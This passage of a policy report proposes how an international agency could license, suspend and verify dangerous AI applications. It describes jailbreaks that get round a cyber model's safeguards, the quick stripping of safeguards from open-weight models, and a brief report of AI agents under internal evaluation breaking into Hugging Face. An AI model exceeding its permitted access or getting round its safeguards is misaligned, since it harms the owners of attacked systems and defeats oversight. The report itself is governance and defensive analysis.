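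None of these rules would give the United States or China a veto. Both have accepted having no veto on the IAEA's Board, but that was a small concession because, as nuclear-armed states, they submit to safeguards only at civilian sites that they volunteer. Going without a veto on an AI board that could restrict their companies would be a much larger concession.

The agency could use weighted voting, in which some members have more votes than others. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* gives the example of ITER, the international fusion project, where the European Union has about 45 per cent of the votes and other members have about 10 per cent each, though many decisions must be unanimous. But ITER's members are sharing the cost of a machine, and votes in proportion to money are easier to justify than votes in proportion to the danger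 a country's companies create.

Forethought also mentions the International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the deep ocean floor and did not attract the United States when it lacked weighted voting. In 1994, states changed its rules to let groups with special interests, such as countries that invest in mining, block decisions. The changes also in effect reserved a seat for the United States. The US Senate has still not approved the Authority's founding treaty, which shows that voting privileges, though they may be necessary to attract a major power, are not enough.

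At first, the drafters should probably require no more than a majority of the designated members. If the United States and China each insist on a veto, the agency will be able to list only applications that both already oppose. That list would still cover biological weapons, and such an agency would be better than one that neither country joins.

### What other states would gain

Most countries have no leading AI developer and would give up very little by agreeing to control one. They would still have to pass laws, staff a regulator and investigate their own residents, so the agency has to offer them something in return.

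Protection is the most important benefit. If an extortionist uses an American service to attack a hospital in Nairobi, Kenya's government can do little today except ask for help. Under the extension, Kenya could complain to the agency, and the American regulator would have to explain how the service had complied with its licence. The 22 elected seats would also give countries such as Kenya a say in which services needed a licence.

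They would also gain expertise, since very few governments can test an advanced model themselves. The leaders who signed the September call wanted countries in all regions to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and Burnham has offered other countries the help of Britain's AI Security Institute. Both offers depend on goodwill. A treaty could give each country a right to see the test results for any listed service on sale there.

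Benefits under a dual mandate would add to this. Huang proposes a technology transfer fund paid for by advanced members, a jointly managed pool of computing power, and technology-sharing conditions in the licences of high-risk systems developed with public money. The last idea needs care, since a licence for a system that designs viruses should not require wider sharing.

China's organisation makes all of this more urgent. A developing country can join it and receive training and cooperation and, judging by the organisation's stated aims, would not have to restrict anything. An agency that offers the same help but requires inspections will look like a worse deal unless it also offers protection from other countries' companies and criminals. Countries can belong to both, and drafters should say so early so that governments do not feel they have to choose.

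### Should companies vote?

Companies know far more about their models than most governments do, and an agency that ignored them would write bad rules. One approach would be to give them votes. Commentary from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) praised the corporate voting rights in the early plans for the Shanghai organisation as a sign of openness. States founded the organisation a year later as an intergovernmental body.

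If the nine companies that signed the Paris declaration were each given a voting seat on the 35-member board, it would have 44 seats. Listing an application would take 30 votes, and 15 would block it. Acting together, the nine companies would need the support of only six governments to keep a service uncontrolled, whereas without company votes it takes 12 governments. The companies would also be voting on their own or their competitors' products. Since most leading developers are American or Chinese, company seats would give those two countries another source of extra influence.

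The International Labour Organization is the usual precedent for giving votes to non-state members. Each country sends four delegates, two from the government, one from employers and one from workers, and each delegate votes individually. Employers have only a quarter of the votes and face workers whose interests are opposed to theirs. AI companies have no comparable opponent with an organisation in every country. Huang sensibly adapts the model into an advisory council, in which developers, affected communities and member states would have an equal voice but governments would still make the decisions.

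It would also be a mistake to regulate companies without consulting them. When the board considers a new entry, the developers are often the only ones who can tell whether a proposed test measures a dangerous ability or an ordinary one. They should advise the board, but the agency should publish their advice so that other experts can challenge it, and companies should have to disclose any relevant test results, including unfavourable ones.

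The companies' statements are consistent with that role. Altman told the Security Council that labs in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that governments accountable to their people must help shape them. Amodei told the Council that managing the risks was bigger than any one company. Both said that their companies would slow down on their own if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for a slower pace.

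## Licensing and restricting applications

Once the board has listed an application, the sample mandate lets the agency decide, directly or through national regulators, which companies may offer it, on what conditions, and when they must stop. Drafters need to choose between these two routes first, because the choice determines who makes most of the later decisions.

A hypothetical company in Toronto runs a service that finds software flaws for 2,000 customers in 40 countries. Thirty-one of those countries, including Canada, belong to the agency, and nine do not. The company rents its model from an American developer and has added tools that let the service write and run a trial attack to confirm that a flaw is real.

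### Who should issue the licence

If the agency licensed companies directly, the Toronto company would need only one license to sell in every member country. A Canadian company and a Chinese one would face the same standard, and no government could favor its own industry. But the agency would need enough engineers and lawyers to examine every applicant in the world. To judge the Toronto service, they would probably have to examine the American developer's model too, and few governments with a leading developer would let foreign officials do that. The agency would also depend on Canadian courts and police to close a company that ignored its decisions.

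If national regulators issued the licences, Canada's regulator, for example, would examine the company applying, and the agency would examine the regulator. This would cost the agency less, and the major powers would find it easier to accept, but some governments are much better at regulating than others. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* lists this unevenness as one of four reasons for handling an AI issue internationally. The others are harm across borders, companies moving to wherever the rules are weakest, and the need for national rules to fit together.

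Setting up a regulator is a lot of work even for a rich country. Ireland only had to apply an existing EU law, yet the bill creating its AI office and the rest of its enforcement system has 139 sections, according to the Oireachtas' *Bill Digest Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). Many of the agency's members would have fewer officials and no such law to start from.

### Certifying states instead of companies

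*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) sets out the fullest plan for certification. Its co-author Reuel had called for the base agency with Marcus a few months earlier. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would write standards for AI companies, data centres and national regulators, and certify states that had put the standards into law and could reliably enforce them. The plan covers only civilian AI and concentrates on models capable enough to threaten public safety.

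States would want a certificate because members would restrict trade with states that lacked one. Each member would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. Members could also refuse to export specialised chips and AI models to such a state. Certification would be necessary but not sufficient for receiving these exports, since governments have other reasons to withhold chips.

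In a stronger version, a state would have to adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate. Under most treaties, each government hopes that another will punish violators. Under this version, a government that did nothing would lose its certificate, so enforcement would go ahead unless states agreed to stop it. Trager and colleagues admit that the stronger version would be harder to launch and that the departure of a few large markets could make it collapse.

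The proposal's main precedent is aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. It cannot ground an aircraft, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if that country's oversight falls short of the international standards. China recognises foreign crew licences only if they meet those standards. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, examines whether governments achieve 11 specified outcomes and puts weak jurisdictions on a "black" or "grey" list.

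The finance precedent shows that governments will change their laws under this sort of pressure. Trager and colleagues report that 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 per cent in 2012, though they say the effect on money laundering is hard to assess. They also credit the aviation system with reducing accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite an enormous increase in passengers. But better engines and navigation must explain much of the fall.

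Officials can see an airliner when it lands at an airport, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified AI service once checked the software in a car's brakes. A ban on all goods with such AI in their supply chains would now cover a large part of world trade, and nobody could apply it consistently. Trager and colleagues themselves expect software to be harder to control than physical products. An extension would only need members to refuse to buy or host listed services from uncertified states. A rival of the Toronto company in such a state would then lose its customers in 31 countries, without anyone having to trace the software in a car.

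Trade pressure would also work better on some states than on others. A small country with a growing AI industry would hurry to comply, while one that shelters extortionists and exports no AI would lose only some imports. Members would find it very hard to decertify the United States, because many of their own companies, like the one in Toronto, rely on American models.

Certification protects trade secrets better than direct licensing because national regulators would examine companies and act as a "firewall", passing on only what the organisation needed. Setting the standards could still reveal secrets. If a developer discovered how to train models with a tenth of the computing power, the organisation might need to know before setting a computing threshold, but telling it might alert rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA, which shows national intelligence to only a few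 staff, who sign nondisclosure agreements. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining it, though other members would then have less reason to adopt it.

For countries that cannot afford a regulator, the organisation would monitor companies at the government's request and leave any penalties to that government. Certification with this option is the better choice for an extension, but an institute in another member state should also repeat the most important tests, because a regulator may still favour a national champion.

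### ControlAI's three licences

Trager and colleagues propose that states license large models, the companies that train them, and data centres, but not applications. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, helps to fill that gap. It proposes that governments turn their AI safety institutes into independent regulators that issue three kinds of licence.

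| Licence | Who needs it | What triggers it | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of large models | A training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | A plan for reducing risks, including how to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Capacity above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second | Tracking hardware and checking customers' identities |
| Application | Developers who build on a licensed model | Building an application, with automatic approval if it adds no significant capability | Keeping modifications within the safety rules |

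The compute threshold is low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach it, and a data centre of that size would need more than three years to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The licence would therefore cover many data centres that could not realistically train a leading model.

The application licence is the most useful of the three for an extension. The Toronto company would need a full review because its tools turn a model that can describe a flaw into a service that can exploit one. A company that only offered the same model through a new website would get automatic approval. But an electricity company that connected an unmodified model to its circuit breakers might also get automatic approval, because the model would be no more capable than before. An extension should require a full review for every application in the schedules, and for any upgrade that takes another application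 past a tested threshold.

An international version of the design could have national regulators issue the licences and the agency's board set the thresholds. In ControlAI's proposal, a national AI Safety Board sets the thresholds and could also order companies to shut down models or applications. The sample mandate leaves out training, so the agency would adopt the application licence but not the training licence. It would then need its own capability tests, because it could not assume that a regulator had already checked the underlying model.

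### The procedure step by step

Neither Trager and colleagues nor ControlAI set deadlines for the individual steps. The periods in this table are suggestions for a system in which national regulators issue the licences. The "home regulator" is the one in the company's country.

| Step | Who decides | Evidence | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Home regulator, using the board's schedules | The company's description and a standard test | 10 days |
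| Notification | Home regulator informs the agency, which informs members | Owner, model, tools and customers' countries | 5 days |
| Risk assessment | Home regulator, with a second institute repeating the main tests | Tests of the service's abilities and safeguards | 30 days, plus one pause of up to 15 |
| Licence and conditions | Home regulator | The assessment and any objections from members | 10 days |
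| Monitoring | Home regulator | Company reports, and new tests after major upgrades | Every three months |
| Incident report | Company reports, home regulator grades the severity | What happened and whom it affected | 24 hours, with a full report in 30 days |
| Suspension | Home regulator, or the director-general in an emergency | Written evidence of serious danger | Immediate, with a board vote within seven days |
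| Renewal | Home regulator | New tests and the record of incidents | Every 12 months |

A company would thus wait 55 days for a licence, or 70 if the regulator paused the assessment.

Classification depends on a good test. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), an order that President Trump issued on 2 June 2026 has the director of the National Security Agency decide which American models count as "covered frontier models". *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) points out that the benchmark is classified. An international agency could not work like that, because other governments could not check the result. But if it published the whole test, developers could train their models to fail it. The agency should publish the type of task and the threshold but keep the exact tasks secret.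 If the threshold is breaking into five of ten simulated networks and the Toronto service breaks into seven, the company needs a licence.

The regulator also has to decide who holds the licence. The law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026) describes a Malaysian bill that distinguishes developers from deployers. A developer shapes what a system can do, while a deployer decides how and under what conditions people use it, and may control its suspension or withdrawal. The deployer should hold the licence, since only the deployer can check customers and switch the service off. The Toronto company is both developer and deployer, because it built the tools and runs the service.

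The Canadian regulator then notifies the agency, which tells the other members. If the service was already on sale when the board listed it, the company should be able to keep selling it while it applies, provided it applies within 30 days. Otherwise each new listing would immediately cut off existing customers.

For the risk assessment, testers would try to make the service attack a system without the owner's consent. The US order allows the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Mondaq reports that officials had earlier considered 90 days, and that the order makes the arrangement voluntary and does not authorise compulsory licensing. Delaying the service would make its customers somewhat less safe. If the Toronto service would otherwise find 40 serious flaws a week in its customers' systems, a 30-day assessment would leave about 170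 undiscovered and a 90-day assessment more than 500.

Moving too fast is also dangerous, because testers can miss flaws in safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US and British governments and private organisations worked with the company and spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards on its model Fable 5 before its release on 9 June 2026. By 12 June, the US government knew of a way around those safeguards.

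Letting trusted defenders use a service during the assessment would reduce the harm from delay without opening the service to everyone. Anthropic has done this with Mythos, a line of models offered to selected institutions for cybersecurity. About 200 firms, including Apple, Cisco and Microsoft, had access in early June, according to Fortune (2026). An international version should let each member government nominate its own hospitals, banks and power companies, so that a company in one country does not choose who gets protection in the others.

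Testing could start before a company applies for a licence. The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a research programme at Cambridge, proposes that developers submit intermediate versions of a model to outside evaluators and log them with the national regulator. The regulator would then have some test results when the application arrives.

The Australian Naval Nuclear Power Safety Regulator can ask for further documents or a revised application before it issues a licence, according to its *Licensing process*. An AI regulator should have the same power, with a time limit so that it cannot stall an unwelcome applicant indefinitely. If it misses the deadline, the international agency should decide within ten days. The regulator's silence should not count as approval, since that would release untested services, or as refusal, since a slow regulator could then block applications by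 delaying.

The Canadian licence should be valid in every member country. Trager and colleagues cite the International Electrotechnical Commission, which bars jurisdictions from repeating one another's tests, partly to keep politics out of testing. Another member could object during the ten days before the licence is issued, but only by identifying a danger that the tests missed.

A licensed company would have to get the owner's consent before its service accesses a live system, check customers' identities, keep records long enough to investigate misuse, and be able to switch off one function without closing the whole service. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, which seems a reasonable minimum. Licensed companies should also tell one another which customers they have refused. Export-control groups have a similar "no undercut" policy, which stops a buyer from going from seller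 to seller until one agrees.

The nine non-members are a harder problem. If the company had to stop selling there, their hospitals would be easier to attack, and an infection that began in one of those hospitals could spread to a member country. The licence could instead allow sales in non-member countries to hospitals, power companies and other defenders whose identity the Canadian regulator has confirmed.

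After release, the company would report how many dangerous requests its filters blocked and how many harmless ones they refused. Both figures matter because attackers are rare. Suppose customers make a million requests a month, 100 of them from attackers, and the filters block 99 per cent of the attackers' requests and 2 per cent of the rest. The filters would block 99 dangerous requests and 19,998 harmless ones, so only about one refusal in 200 would involve an attacker. A regulator that looked only at missed attacks would push the company to refuse even more harmless requests, such as those from hospital technicians. Finding companies that operate without a licence is a matter for verification.

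### Reporting incidents

In the fourth month, an extortionist opens an account with forged papers, claims that a hospital in Nairobi has consented to a test, and uses the service to break in. When the company finds out, it has 24 hours to tell the Canadian regulator, which immediately warns the agency and Kenya. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident in most cases, and two days if it seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Even two days could be too long, because the extortionist can use the same flaw against every other hospital that uses the same records software.

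The first report should identify the software but not explain how to exploit the flaw, because only the software's maker needs that information before a repair is ready. If the agency collected the details of every unrepaired flaw, intelligence services would want to steal them to break into computers.

The regulator then has to judge how serious the incident is. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The draft, described in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), scores how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs, and how easily others can find it. The forged papers would score fairly low, since they opened one account and gave no other customer new abilities. The regulator could order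 better identity checks and leave the licence in place.

The scale would be a good starting point for the agency. However, it measures danger relative to existing tools, so a technique's score will fall as attackers' tools improve, even if the technique does just as much harm. The agency should therefore record the possible damage separately. It should also score incidents itself or have national regulators do so, because companies have an incentive to score their own incidents low.

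### Emergency suspension

A worse incident would be a short message, posted online, that makes the Toronto service attack live systems without checking for consent. If the message works for any customer on the first try, the company has to disable the attack function within hours, and a board of 35 governments cannot meet and vote that quickly.

The United States suspended a service of this kind in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

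The department acted quickly, but its procedure was poor in most other respects. Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (Just Security, 2026) noted that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order had not needed review by other departments (S&P Global, 2026). Treating online access to a model as an export was new, and an American customer with employees in Canada went to court (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026).

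The suspension also took a tool away from defenders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the suspension weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. A group of US organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure got Mythos 5 back after 14 days. The Commerce Department withdrew the whole order on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to proactively look for security risks and address them.

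Outsiders cannot tell whether the order was justified. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The company had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion. Kessler maintained that the department had evaluated the risks itself, but Congress heard no details. Independent testers could probably have settled the question within a few days by repeating the experiment.

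An extension could keep the speed and avoid most of the other faults. The home regulator should be able to suspend a service immediately. If it has not acted within 24 hours of a warning, the director-general should be able to suspend the service in every member country. That order would expire after seven days unless at least 18 of the 35 board members confirmed it, for up to 30 days at a time. Under the 30-day limit in MIRI's draft treaty, an order like the American one could have begun and ended without any vote.

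The order should also be as narrow as possible. In the Toronto case, it would disable the tool that runs attacks but let the service keep scanning code. Defenders nominated by member governments would keep full access if the company could watch their accounts closely. A total shutdown should require evidence that a narrower order would fail.

To correct mistaken suspensions quickly, the director-general should give the company written evidence within 24 hours. Testers from two other member states would then have three days to reproduce the danger. If they could not, the suspension would end without a board decision, and the agency would publish their findings once it was safe to do so. The agency could refund customers' fees for the lost days, but full compensation for lost business would probably make a director-general too hesitant to act in a real emergency.

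In the Toronto case, the testers reproduce the attack on the second day. The company changes its filters, the testers fail to get past them on the fifth day, and the director-general restores the tool before the board has to vote. But changing the filters can also make the tool refuse more harmless requests. After the June incident, Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also refused more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Canadian regulator should therefore check again a month later how often the filters miss attacks and how often they refuse harmless requests.

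### Renewal and open-weight models

After a year, the Canadian regulator tests the service again and compares it with what attackers can get elsewhere. The board should use the same comparison to set its thresholds. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft for the United Kingdom, would require a minister to publish the reasons for certain safety rules, including evidence that they restrict no more than necessary, and to review the rules at least every six months. The board could review its thresholds on the same timetable.

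Open-weight models are the main reason a threshold may stop being useful. If the Toronto company built its service on one, the licence would still work, because the company has an address, customer records and a way to switch the service off. But an extortionist who downloaded the same model and ran it himself would not apply for a licence, and the director-general would have no service to suspend.

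This may already limit what a suspension can achieve. Kimi K2.7 was one of the models that reproduced the June findings. Its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot, has published the parameters of earlier Kimi models. Suspending Fable 5 could do little to stop an attacker who already had an equally useful model on their own computer.

Controls on hardware would not solve the problem either. Keep the Future Human, an essay on controlling advanced AI, points out that software, unlike hardware, costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders easily. But running a model takes much less hardware than training it. A single server with eight H100 chips can run many open-weight models, yet it has less than a tenth of the capacity that would trigger ControlAI's compute licence. A threshold low enough to include that server would also cover many universities and small businesses.

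The agency has more influence before a developer publishes a model's parameters than afterwards. The rules could treat publishing a model that tests above a set threshold as supplying a listed application, so that the developer would need a licence first. Testers would have to remove the model's safeguards and add attack tools, since any user could do the same. They should also be stricter than they are with a hosted service, because nobody can recall a published model. The licence requirement would work only if China took part.

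Once open-weight models can do as much as the Toronto service, licensing that service mostly burdens defenders. The director-general should then raise the threshold, even though the danger remains, because hospitals' best protection is to find and repair their flaws before an attacker does. A service below the new threshold would no longer be on the list, so the agency could provide one to the hospital in Nairobi under its other duty, widening access to AI.

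## Checking compliance

The Toronto company tells the Canadian regulator that it gets the owner's consent before its service accesses a live system, knows who its customers are, and keeps records of what they do. The regulator relies on these promises when it licenses the company, and Canada has promised the agency that the regulator checks them. Like the other 30 members, Canada has also promised that nobody on its territory supplies or uses a prohibited application. An inspector needs different evidence for each promise and will rarely be equally sure that all of them are being kept.

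### What an inspector has to establish

A ban is the hardest kind of rule to check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state can prove it has an ability by demonstrating it, but cannot demonstrate that no team in the country is doing forbidden work. Inspectors deal with this partly by starting from what a state has declared and searching separately for anything it left out. If the forbidden work needs a scarce ingredient, they can also add up how much of that ingredient lawful work uses, because only the remainder is available for anything else.

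Even with a scarce ingredient to count, the IAEA often cannot confirm that all of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use. In its findings for 2024 (reposted by Energy Jobline, 2025), it reached that conclusion for 75 of the 137 states that had accepted the stronger inspections. For another 61 of them, it could confirm this only for the material they had declared. An AI agency would have less to count, so it should never certify that a state is free of prohibited uses. It would be more honest to report that inspectors found no sign of any, and to list the checks they made.

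A licensed service is easier to check because the inspector knows whom to ask. But a hospital technician and an extortionist can send it the same requests, so the inspector would need proof of the system owner's consent as well as the logs. She could pick 50 scans of live systems at random and ask each system's owner whether they had agreed. If 5 per cent of all such scans lacked consent, her sample would have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

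The agency should judge a regulator by looking at its decisions. It could choose ten licences, repeat the main tests behind them, and check whether the results match. It should also ask how many officials can run such tests, how often the regulator has refused or suspended a licence, and whether it reported incidents on time. If a regulator has never refused a licence, the agency should ask why, though the reason may be that the applicants were good.

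| Evidence | Is a prohibited use absent? | Does a licensed use keep to its conditions? | Does the regulator do its job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | A starting point, limited to what the state admits | Identify the service, model, tools and data centre | List staff, licences and refusals |
| Company records | Useful only for companies that keep them | The best evidence of who used the service, on what and with whose consent | Inspectors can compare them with the regulator's files |
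| Tests of deployed systems | Show whether a service on sale gives prohibited help | Show whether its safeguards work | Show whether the regulator's own tests were sound |
| Data-centre visits | Weak, because visitors see machines and not purposes | Can help confirm which model is running | Little use |
| Whistleblowers | Sometimes the only evidence | Can expose false records | Can expose pressure to approve a company |

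Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that testing the services a company sells reveals nothing about systems it uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under evaluation inside OpenAI, so tests of public products would have given no warning. The agency would also need reports on internal use, at least for companies whose models pass the test for a listed application.

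Whistleblowers can expose some violations that other checks miss. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the Soviet Union's biological weapons programme stayed secret until defectors exposed it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as highly feasible within a year, but estimates that AI tools that examine secret data and report only what is safe to share would take one to four years. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would void any non-disclosure agreement that stopped someone from reporting a violation and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

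An AI agency should copy those protections, which are cheap and need no new technology. But Baker and colleagues caution that the value of a whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A company with 300 employees will find it hard to keep a false set of records secret, but three extortionists who share the proceeds may never report one another.

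### Counting hardware and observing uses

Most research on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of large models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, for example, reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training runs and data centres. Some need no access to the suspected country, some need its permission, and some depend on rules about advanced chips.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, partly so that governments would have no reason to intrude on smaller users.

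Proposals for checking compliance concentrate on chips because chips are specialised and, in large numbers, take up a lot of space. Data and algorithms take up almost none, and electricity has many other uses. An inspector can count the chips in a building, compare the total with sales records and return the next year to check that they are still there. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) mentions early results suggesting that patterns of electricity use can help distinguish AI training from other kinds of computing. This would help enforce a limit on training, but an inspector could not use it to determine whether a model already in use was helping a hospital technician or an extortionist.

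Harack and colleagues give four reasons why use is generally harder to regulate than development:

- People use models in many places, on many kinds of equipment and for many purposes.
- Checking what they do exposes more private and security-sensitive information.
- A small amount of use can be enough to do serious harm, so inspectors have to examine a large share of it.
- Most existing methods of proving what a model computed are many times slower than the computation itself.

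The third reason matters most for an extension. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent of the computing in a data centre with 10,000 chips, the missing 1 per cent is equivalent to 100 chips, too few to matter much for a limit on the largest training runs. But a single server with eight chips can run many open-weight models, so an inventory accurate enough for a training treaty is almost no help in checking limits on applications.

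Harack and colleagues are still fairly optimistic about data centres. They think states could verify compliance with detailed rules on the computing done there after about five years of serious effort, although not today. In one of their schemes, the operator's equipment produces a short code for each exchange with a model. The code, called a cryptographic commitment, reveals nothing about the exchange but would no longer match if anyone altered the record. Inspectors then choose exchanges at random, and the operator sends those records to a neutral data centre that both sides have checked. A program there tests the records against the rules and reports only the result.

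This would suit the Toronto service, since the company could prove it had kept to its licence without showing inspectors its customers' code. But the scheme covers only computers whose owners have installed the equipment. An agency for applications should therefore rely mainly on company records and tests, and use hardware counts to find companies large enough to be offering a listed service without a licence. If the United States and China later agree to limit training, they could ask the agency to count chips for that purpose too.

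### The Chatham House objection

Some critics think nuclear inspection is the wrong model. In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) argue that the IAEA succeeds because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These materials have measurable signatures, and routine inspections can detect tiny traces of them. AI is intangible, general-purpose software that companies increasingly design for mass use. Afina and Lewis conclude that AI would be difficult or impossible to contain, especially as open-source AI spreads, and that IAEA-style verification would not work.

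Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy made a similar argument in comments to Lenta.ru in October 2026. He said verifying a comprehensive AI ban was "practically impossible" because the most advanced work may be secret, the technology has a great many users, and much of it has both civilian and military purposes.

If a nuclear plant's books show 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 99, they know that a kilogram is missing or that someone has measured badly. But copying an AI model leaves the original in place, so a complete inventory can't show that nobody has copied it, however much inspection methods improve.

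But measuring material is only part of the IAEA's work. In 2025, the agency collected nearly 1,000 samples, maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, bought more than 2,800 satellite images and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Much of this work is watching places and checking whether accounts agree, which does not require a radioactive substance. Kozyulin's argument is also about a comprehensive ban, and it is weaker against licences for a few applications, because most licensed companies want to stay in business and have to keep records anyway.

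### Which nuclear tools transfer

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) listed 24 tools that the IAEA's safeguards department uses to evaluate states, and looked for an equivalent of each that could apply to developing AI models or to computing hardware. The tools belong to three streams of information: what states report, what the agency collects itself, and everything else, such as news reports and information about one state from another. For each equivalent, she considered how technically complex it would be, whether it required countries to cooperate, who would be willing to adopt it, and whether it could be ready within a year. She took no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI.

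Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material and can't be applied directly to AI. Krawec discusses three others in detail. The last column of the table adds what would change if an agency with the extended powers existed.

| IAEA tool | Krawec's AI version | Her rating | Effect of an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System, a database of public information | A public database of model releases, research, company announcements and chip shipments | High | Analysts could add advertisements for unlicensed services, court cases and reported attacks |
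| Voluntary Reporting Scheme, for information that states need not provide | Developers publish incidents, audits and the results of attempts to defeat their safeguards | Medium | Incident reports would become compulsory for licensed services |
| Physical Inventory Listing, an itemised list of nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the chips and other hardware in a data centre | Low | The agency could demand the list, but would learn little about uses |

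The database scores highest because nobody needs permission to build it. The IAEA's version searches for chosen keywords and adds new material twice a day. Software labels each item by country and facility and predicts how relevant it is. Analysts then correct the labels, which takes each of them between five minutes and an hour a day. The base agency could start something similar before governments agree on any inspections.

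Krawec gives hardware inventories a low rating for mainly political reasons, since they require a central body with the power to make companies report, and no such body exists. An extension would create one, so the rating would rise. The inventories would still be of limited use. The IAEA checks for missing material by comparing its lists with physical measurements, and an AI agency could do this for chips but not for copies of a model.

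The IAEA's practice of comparing the three streams of information may be the best one to copy. Suppose the Toronto company reports no incidents for three months and the regulator's tests find nothing wrong, but police in Nairobi have a case file in which an extortionist names the service. Each document might look normal by itself, but an analyst who reads them together has good reason to ask the company for its records.

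Krawec's study covers models and hardware, so it does not test how well the tools would work for applications. Her ratings are one researcher's judgements of feasibility, and nobody has tried the tools on AI companies. The ratings are a sensible guide to which tools to build first, but they do not show that the tools would catch violations.

### Open-weight models

The inspection methods described so far work best when a company runs the model. With an open-weight model, the user may have the only record of what happened.

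*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting access to open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative could make matters worse, because people would turn to informal channels or to providers in other jurisdictions, and governments would see less of what they did. It cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey shows that many people ignore workplace bans. It is weaker evidence about open-weight models, because it asked about public tools and an office rule is much easier to ignore than a licence requirement for a developer.

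The essay has better evidence that existing controls miss these models. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and ordinary computers can run the smaller ones. Britain's AI Security Institute found that users could remove a model's safeguards within minutes. Removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so rules that apply only above a threshold of training compute do not cover it.

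The essay proposes moving the checks into hardware. Chips could confirm which software they were running, and public authorities could subsidise monitored cloud services so that people had less reason to go elsewhere. The cloud services are a good idea. Checks built into chips would take much longer because older chips lack them, and the essay acknowledges both this problem and the risk to civil liberties. These checks would also suit an extension poorly, because they would have to cover personal computers to catch small harmful uses. A treaty that required monitoring on every laptop would be worse than most of the dangers it addressed.

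An agency could instead check the people and places that remain visible, such as developers before they publish powerful models and hosting companies that run those models for customers. Some listed applications also need something physical. Anyone who designs a virus on a private computer still has to make it, so inspectors can check whether companies that make DNA to order are screening their orders. Similarly, a grid operator cannot hide the power grid from inspectors. Open-weight models therefore mainly make it harder to verify rules on software attacks, where the harm may involve only computers.

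The treaty could require governments to investigate those attacks, and investigations are much easier to observe than the attacks themselves. If Kenya traces 12 attacks to a member state and sends it the evidence, the agency can ask how many investigations that state opened and what came of them. The answers would show whether the government was protecting extortionists, which is the part of the problem that a treaty between governments is most likely to change. They would not show how many other people were misusing a model in private.

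### What random inspections can find

No agency could visit every licensed company every year. Suppose that members have declared 200 sites, five of which are in breach, and that inspectors visit 40 at random. The chance that all 40 are compliant is

160/200 × 159/199 × 158/198 × 157/197 × 156/196 ≈ 0.32.

Each fraction is the chance that one more offender escapes selection, given that the previous ones did. The inspectors therefore have about a 68 per cent chance of visiting at least one offender.

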